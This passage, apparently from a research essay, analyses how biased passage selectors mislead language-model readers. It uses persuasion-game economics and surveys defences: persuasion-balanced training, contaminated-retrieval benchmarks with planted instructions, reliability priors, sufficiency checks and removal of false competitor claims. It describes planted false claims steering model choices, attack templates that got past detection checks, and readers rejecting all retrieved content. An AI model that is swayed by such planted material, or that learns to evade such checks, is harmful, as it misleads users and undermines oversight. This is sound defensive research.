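| Up to three reports from the selector in favour | −2.28 | 0 |
| Up to three reports from each of two opposed selectors | +0.01 | +0.18 |
| As many reports as each opposed selector wants to show | +0.28 | +0.28 |

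With the limit, the rival prevents nearly all the harm to the naive reader but gives it almost no useful information. The reader that accounts for the rules gains more because it can draw conclusions when one side runs out of reports. If the opposing selector has only two unfavourable reports to show, the other eight must be favourable, and the product is good with probability 0.99. The naive reader counts only the three favourable and two unfavourable reports it is shown, and estimates the probability at 0.70.

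Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, studied senders who choose what to investigate, as the prosecutor does. They found that competition can increase or reduce the information revealed, and identified the condition under which it never reveals less than collusion would. Roughly, whatever the others do, each sender must be able to bring about any possible outcome that is more informative. A sender that would benefit from revealing more can then always do so, and the others can't take information back.

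Adding a defence lawyer to the prosecutor's example shows how this works. Under the prosecutor's best rule, 60 of the 100 defendants get the result "guilty", and 30 of those 60 are innocent. A defence lawyer who wants acquittals and can order any test would have all 60 tested again, which would clear the 30. When the judge thinks guilt is possible but less than 50% likely, the prosecutor would gain from another test. One side always wants more testing until every case is settled, so all 100 verdicts are correct. In the 2011 version of the paper, Gentzkow and Kamenica give a condition under which fully opposed senders reveal everything.

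They also note that competition can leave the receiver worse off when the outcomes with and without it aren't comparable. This could happen if competing senders revealed more about one aspect of a question but less about another, and the receiver cared mostly about the second.

Passage selectors can easily fail to meet the condition. If two selectors share five places in a context, each passage that one adds may displace one that the other would have shown, so a selector can reduce the information its rival provides. Giving each selector its own places would prevent this, but a selector with three places may still be unable to supply the evidence needed to settle a question.

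Senders can also compete by each describing their own offer, as shops do. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) studies equally placed senders who compete for one receiver by revealing how good their proposals are. It proves that each sender reveals more as the number of senders grows, and that disclosure becomes complete in the limit of infinitely many senders. An AI shopping assistant, however, may be able to consider only a few offers, and the sellers may be far from equally placed.

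### When a second selector adds little

A rival selector can't reveal evidence that it also misses. If two selectors each independently overlook a decisive passage in 20% of cases, both overlook it in only 4%. But if they overlook it because their shared retriever never returned it, both miss it in 20%. Using two different language models may not help much, since the models in the murder-mystery experiment all left out the same alibi. Shared blind spots matter less for a Morgana, which only has to find the tricks that Merlin uses.

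Unequal skill between rival selectors can harm the reader as much as having no rival. If each selector normally shows three reports, but the one opposing the product fails and shows none in one case in five, the naive reader's average result falls from +0.01 to −0.44. Because the reader gains so little from the rivalry, a failure rate above about 0.6% leaves the reader worse off than with no reports at all.

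Rival selectors may also both prefer to hide the same fact. Selectors working for two makers of aspartame-sweetened drinks would compete over which drink the reader recommends, but neither would gain by showing IARC's classification of aspartame. Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition doesn't solve this, because it guarantees only that competing senders reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded. For example, a second prosecutor who also wants convictions could leave the judge with the same 30 wrong verdicts.

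Two selectors that are both rewarded for correct answers have the same goal. If they make the same guess, both may leave out the evidence against it, and the reader may take their agreement as confirmation. Developers can give the selectors a reason to disagree by assigning them opposite answers, but then one selector will always be arguing for a wrong answer.

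## Readers that check, discount or abstain

A developer who can't retrain the selector can still change the reader. If the reader gives less weight to everything it reads, misleading contexts will affect it less, but so will informative ones. Any change therefore has to help the reader tell the two apart.

### Training a reader to accept some arguments and resist others

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, showed that such training easily overshoots. They had two small models discuss trivia questions and generated several possible replies at each turn, so each conversation formed a tree. A reply scored one point if it gave the right answer, plus one for every right answer in the replies that followed from it. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies. Some pairs taught the model to keep a right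 answer under pressure, and others to give up a wrong one.

The table shows how often Llama 3.1 70B ended with the right answer after another speaker had argued against its current one.

| Training pairs | Misleading argument | Correct argument | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Both, balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

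Training only on resistance almost destroyed the model's ability to accept a correction. But it scored best on a test where an adversary argued only for false claims. The model adopted 15.1% of them, compared with 22.7% after balanced training and 60.8% with no training. A developer who tested only on misleading arguments would have picked the resistance-only model, even though the balanced one was better overall.

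Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption from Contaminated Retrieval*, applied a similar idea to retrieved text. Their benchmark, SelectBench, mixes the passages that support an answer with false statements, bad advice about which evidence to trust, and planted instructions. The reward was 1 for a correct and complete answer that adopted none of the planted material, −1 for adopting any of it, and 0 for other failures. (A model that never used the search tool also got −1.)

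Training produced only small gains. Qwen3.5 4B met the full standard on 22.5% of 325 test questions before training, 25.5% after training with fixed rules for the reward, and 26.5% after training with rewards from a judge model. Neither gain was statistically significant once Chen and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. The trained models followed planted instructions slightly more often than before, though this difference could also be due to chance. The version trained with the judge model did as well as the untrained model on general knowledge and on ordinary HotpotQA questions.

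The low scores are partly due to how the test counts adoption. The untrained model answered 84.9% of the questions correctly, but most of those answers failed because a planted phrase appeared somewhere in the output, including the written reasoning. A model that repeats a false claim to reject it can fail unless the rejection is right next to the phrase. The rule-based reward used the same phrase matching, so it may have discouraged the reader from discussing bad evidence at all.

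Rejecting everything is already a common failure. In a pilot test where some results contained unsafe material, the 4B model rejected all of the retrieved content in 55% of cases, and a 9B model did so in 70%.

### Weighing the context against what the reader knows

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also studied when a small model with balanced training changed its answer. The probabilities the model gave to its own answer and to the alternative predicted 96% of its decisions. In effect, it had learned to choose whichever answer it rated more plausible. This strategy is only as good as the model's knowledge, and it ignores how reliable the source usually is.

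Pham Van and Tran (2026) argue in *Don't Pick a Winner* that a reader also needs to know π, the share of contexts that are right in the setting where it works. They score a right answer as 1, a wrong one as −1 and an abstention as 0. An answer that is right with probability q is then worth q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average, so the reader should answer only if q is above 1/2.

No fixed rule for resolving conflicts does well at every value of π. Suppose a reader's answers from memory are right 60% of the time. If it always follows the context, it scores 0.8 when 90% of contexts are right and −0.4 when 30% are. If it always relies on memory, it scores 0.2 in both cases. A reader given π can at least pick the better rule for each case.

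Some methods try to do without π by measuring how much the context changes the model's probabilities. One of them, AdaCAD, gives the context more weight the more it disagrees with the model. But disagreement doesn't show whether the context or the model is wrong. When Llama 3.1 8B read false contexts, AdaCAD gave them about the same weight whether the model's own answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367). On questions the model could answer without help, AdaCAD answered wrongly with 69.7% of false contexts, compared with 19.9% for an ordinary reader.

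In the system that Pham Van and Tran built, the model first writes notes on what it knows about the facts in the context. It does this six times, because facts it knows tend to recur and guesses don't. A small network estimates how likely each note is to be true. The reader then states separately what the context says and what it knows, and a classifier gives each candidate answer a probability, P. They trained this classifier on data in which a quarter of contexts were right (π₀ = 0.25). For a different setting, the user enters π and the system adjusts answers that come from the context:

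logit P′ = logit P + logit π − logit π₀,

where logit P is the logarithm of the odds, P/(1 − P). If the classifier gives the context's answer a probability of 50% and three quarters of contexts are right in the new setting, the odds rise from 1 to 9 and the probability to 90%.

They tested the system on questions that each came with a right, an incomplete, a false and a self-contradictory context. With Qwen3.5 35B, its score (the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones) was 45.3 points, compared with 29.4 for the best existing method. With Llama 3.1 8B, it was 35.0, compared with 27.5. The improvement came mostly from bad contexts. On false contexts, the Qwen system scored 17.9, while an ordinary reader scored −63.9. Each question took five to six seconds.

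The method can't help a reader that has no relevant knowledge. On questions about housing law, where the model's own answers were wrong 60% of the time, the Qwen system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for an ordinary reader. The classifier's probabilities also transferred badly to another benchmark, where they averaged 49% for answers that were right 18% of the time.

The adjustment for π is exact only if right and wrong contexts each resemble their counterparts in the training data. A selector that is still being trained could break this condition by learning what the reader accepts. Its wrong contexts would come to resemble right ones, and the adjustment would then be inexact even with the correct value of π.

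### Abstaining when the evidence is insufficient

Relevant passages may not be enough to establish an answer. *SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) checks whether they are enough before the system answers. A small language model compares the proposed answer with each passage and estimates whether the passage supports it, contradicts it or does neither. A simple classifier then labels the combined evidence as supporting the answer, refuting it or insufficient, based on these estimates, how much they conflict and how uncertain the retrieval was.

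Looking at the passages together matters when an answer depends on two facts. One passage can look like strong support while the passage with the other fact is missing. The system answers only if the label is "supported" and the score

P(supported) − βu

is high enough, where u measures uncertainty and β sets how much it counts.

Qiu and colleagues compared SURE-RAG with averaging the estimates for the separate passages, using test cases built from HotpotQA. When each system answered only the 30% of cases it scored highest, 16.4% of SURE-RAG's answers lacked sufficient support, compared with 25.9% for averaging. When each answered 50% of cases, the figures were 36.0% and 37.8%, and at 70% SURE-RAG did slightly worse than averaging.

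Leaving most questions unanswered was a smaller loss than it sounds, because at most about 38% of the cases had evidence that supported the answer, judging by the paper's scores. Any system that answered 70% of the cases would have lacked support for at least 45% of its answers.

These HotpotQA cases were artificial, and SURE-RAG's clear advantage over GPT-4o on them didn't carry over to HaluBench, a collection of answers labelled for whether their context supports them. There, SURE-RAG scored 0.33 for detecting unsupported answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-4o, now an old model, scored 0.74.

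The check also can't detect one-sided selection. A verifier given only the three favourable test reports from the earlier example would have no reason to abstain. Balancing the evidence by stance, which worked against planted one-sided documents, comes closer to solving this because it examines candidate documents outside the context.

### Marking who said what

A reader might discount a claim if it knew the claim came from someone with a stake in it. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, tested this by showing models catalogue entries for two software packages and asking which package they would install. Each entry contained facts recorded by the catalogue, such as the date of the last release, and a description by the publisher. In 72 test cases, one publisher's description made a false claim about the other package, for example that its development had been frozen.

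None of these descriptions contained an instruction. In one example, the model chose the package whose publisher had made the false claim, even though the honestly described package had 69 times as many weekly downloads and a release fourteen months newer.

The table shows results for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite under five treatments of the text. The last column gives the share of choices between real packages, with no planted claims, that changed under each treatment.

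| Treatment | False claim succeeded | Ordinary choices changed |
|---|---|---|
| Description attributed to its publisher | 72 of 72 | 6.2% |
| Attribution and a general warning | 51 of 72 | 9.3% |
| Claim kept, inside a disclaimer | 3 of 72 | 2.8% |
| Claim removed | 0 of 72 | 2.6% |
| Whole description removed | 0 of 72 | 21.0% |

Attribution failed because the model repeated the source of the claim and then reasoned as if the claim were true. In one reply, it noted that a package called ulidforge had the more recent release. It then wrote that the documentation for the rival package, monoid-go, "explicitly states" that ulidforge had been retired, and it chose monoid-go. The model correctly identified the source but drew no conclusion from it. The claim was what economists call cheap talk, since any publisher could write the same about any competitor. Attribution helps only if the reader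 also considers whether the publisher would have made the claim even if it were false.

The disclaimer was much more explicit. It named the publisher, said that nobody had verified the claim and told the model not to base its choice on it. It still backfired in some cases, because the model misread the disclaimer as an official warning about the honest package.

Louck and colleagues therefore recommend acting on the source instead of just disclosing it. Under their rule, publishers may describe their own packages but may not make claims about other people's unless the catalogue has authorised them to. A language model finds sentences that break the rule, and the system removes them before the reader sees the entry, without anyone having to determine whether the claims are true.

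The check flagged only 0.9% of 645 pairs of real listings. With two reader models, removing the flagged sentences stopped 130 of the 131 false claims that had succeeded. It changed none of the 348 ordinary choices, which were tested with only one of the two models. Thirteen other models varied widely in how much they needed this protection. Without it, the false claims succeeded in none of 24 cases with GPT-5.5, 10 of 24 with Claude Opus 5 and 63 of 72 with Mistral Nemo. Across all thirteen, about a tenth of the false claims that had succeeded still did so after the flagged sentences were removed.

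The rule would delete a true warning that a competitor's package has a security hole, unless the catalogue had authorised the person who wrote it. It also does nothing about false claims that publishers make about their own products. It depends on knowing who wrote each sentence, which a selector that quotes can pass on but a compressor that merges several sources into one summary usually loses.

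### Does it help to fix the reading rule first?

All of these methods commit the reader to a way of treating evidence before it sees any. In the prosecutor's case, a binding promise by the judge was very valuable because the prosecutor chose what to investigate with that promise in mind. But commitment often adds nothing when the evidence already exists and the sender can only choose what to show.

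Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, analyse a listener who can check only one of two facts, much like a reader with room for one passage. Each fact has a value that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the listener wants to accept a request only if the two values add up to at least 1. The speaker knows both values and always wants acceptance. A listener who ignores the speaker, always checks the same fact and accepts when its value is at least 1/2 is wrong a quarter of the time.

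The listener does better by letting the speaker choose which value to show and accepting only if that value is at least 2/3. The listener then rejects a justified request when both values are below 2/3 but add up to at least 1, which has probability 1/18. It accepts an unjustified request when either value is at least 2/3 but the two add up to less than 1, which has probability 1/9. The total probability of a mistake is 1/6, and Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule does better. In this example, the reader benefits from letting a biased selector choose the evidence by holding that evidence to a higher standard.

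The listener doesn't need to promise anything, because the rule is also the best response to what the speaker shows. If the speaker can't show a value of at least 2/3, the request is justified only one time in eight, so the listener would reject it anyway. They prove that an optimal rule always has this property in their model.

Hart, Kremer and Perry (2015) similarly conclude in *Evidence Games* that a dean who wants to set a professor's salary to match the professor's value gains nothing by announcing a salary rule in advance. Half of all professors have no evidence and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good evidence and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad evidence and are worth 30. Professors with bad evidence hide it, so the dean pays 90 for good evidence and 50, the average value of the rest, for none. To get professors to reveal bad evidence, the dean would have to pay more for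 it than for silence. The worst professors would then earn more than better ones, which is never worthwhile for the dean.

This equivalence depends on every professor wanting as high a salary as possible. In another of their examples, half of the professors have no evidence, are worth 60 and want as much as they can get. The other half have bad evidence and are worth 30, but they want a salary as close as possible to 50, because higher pay would bring duties they dislike.

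If the dean decides case by case, professors with bad evidence hide it, because showing it would get them 30 and they want 50. The dean therefore pays everyone 45, and the average squared error is 15² = 225.

Now suppose the dean announces a binding rule that pays 30 for bad evidence and slightly more than 70 for none. Professors with bad evidence then prefer to show it, since 30 is closer to 50 than the higher salary is. The dean pays these professors what they are worth and overpays the others by about 10, so the average squared error falls to about 50. Paying 35 and just over 65 would cut it to about 25. The rule has to be binding because a dean who sees no evidence knows that the professor is worth 60 and would rather pay that. If professors expected the dean to pay 60, those with bad evidence would hide it again.

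A seller's selector, whose goal is to get a product accepted whatever the facts, resembles the professors in the salary negotiation where commitment gained nothing. A frozen reader facing it benefits more from a well-chosen standard of evidence than from the ability to make promises. But Hart and colleagues prove their equivalence by assuming that the sender can disclose everything, which a length limit often prevents.

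### When the reader can pay to check

A reader could also spend time or computing to look up the missing evidence. In *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking*, Lukyanov and Safaryan (2026) study an audience whose members can each pay to learn the truth. If a member thinks a claim is true with probability μ, and their loss is the squared error of their estimate, their expected loss without checking is μ(1 − μ), so they check if it costs less than that.

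A misleading selection can weaken this protection by making the reader too confident to use it. In the ten-reports example, the naive reader assigns a probability of 0.93 to the product being good, so a check is worth at most about 0.07 to it. A reader that took the selection rule into account would assign 0.62, and a check would be worth up to 0.24.

Easier checking can also change what the sender reveals. Lukyanov and Safaryan conclude that the sender then sends a less informative message, because bold claims prompt receivers to check. Their result depends on the assumption that the sender can't commit to disclosing evidence it would later prefer to withhold. Under their payoff formula, a sender that could commit to any disclosure rule would reveal everything, however easy checking was. They also cite earlier work on a single receiver, in which the sender may reveal more to make checking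 unnecessary. A selector with one reader is closer to that case, so easier checking needn't make it less informative.

### The price of distrust

How much a reader should discount its context depends on the stakes as well as the selector. With the earlier stakes for the ten test reports (a gain of 1 or a loss of 9), a reader that takes three reports at face value gains 0.05 on average if they were chosen at random and loses 2.28 on average if a biased selector chose them. A reader that ignores all reports scores 0. Ignoring the reports is therefore better if more than about 2% of contexts come from the biased selector.

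If accepting a bad product loses only 1, a reader that takes reports at face value accepts whenever at least two of the three are favourable. It earns 0.28 on average when the reports are chosen at random, and about 0.07 even when the biased selector shows as many favourable reports as it can. Ignoring the reports would now be a mistake with either selector. A single level of suspicion for all questions will therefore be too low for some decisions and too high for others.

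A selector can also learn to exploit any fixed discount. If the reader judges answers by plausibility, the selector can look for wrong answers that the reader already finds plausible. If a verifier has to approve the evidence, the selector can leave out passages that would make approval less likely.

The usual correctness reward would encourage this. In s3, a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0, so the selector gains whenever it turns an abstention into an answer with any chance of being right. Under Pham Van and Tran's scoring, a wrong answer would earn the selector −1, so it would gain from turning an abstention into an answer only if that answer was more likely right than wrong.

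None of these experiments retrained a selector against the improved reader. Louck and colleagues came closest, giving an attacker access to their check and to a second check for suspicious wording. Of the attacker's 30 templates for false claims, 27 got past both checks every time, but the 29 templates they went on to test changed only 6 of 348 decisions. The wording that escaped detection was mostly too vague to persuade the model.

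This is encouraging, but the attacker searched for wording that would pass the checks and measured its effect on the reader only afterwards. A selector trained on the reader's final choice would optimise for passing the checks and influencing the reader at the same time. Training the reader against a hostile selector would prepare it for some of these adaptations, and developers who control the real selector can also penalise that selector for misconduct. Without these measures, they would have to retest the reader whenever the selector changes.
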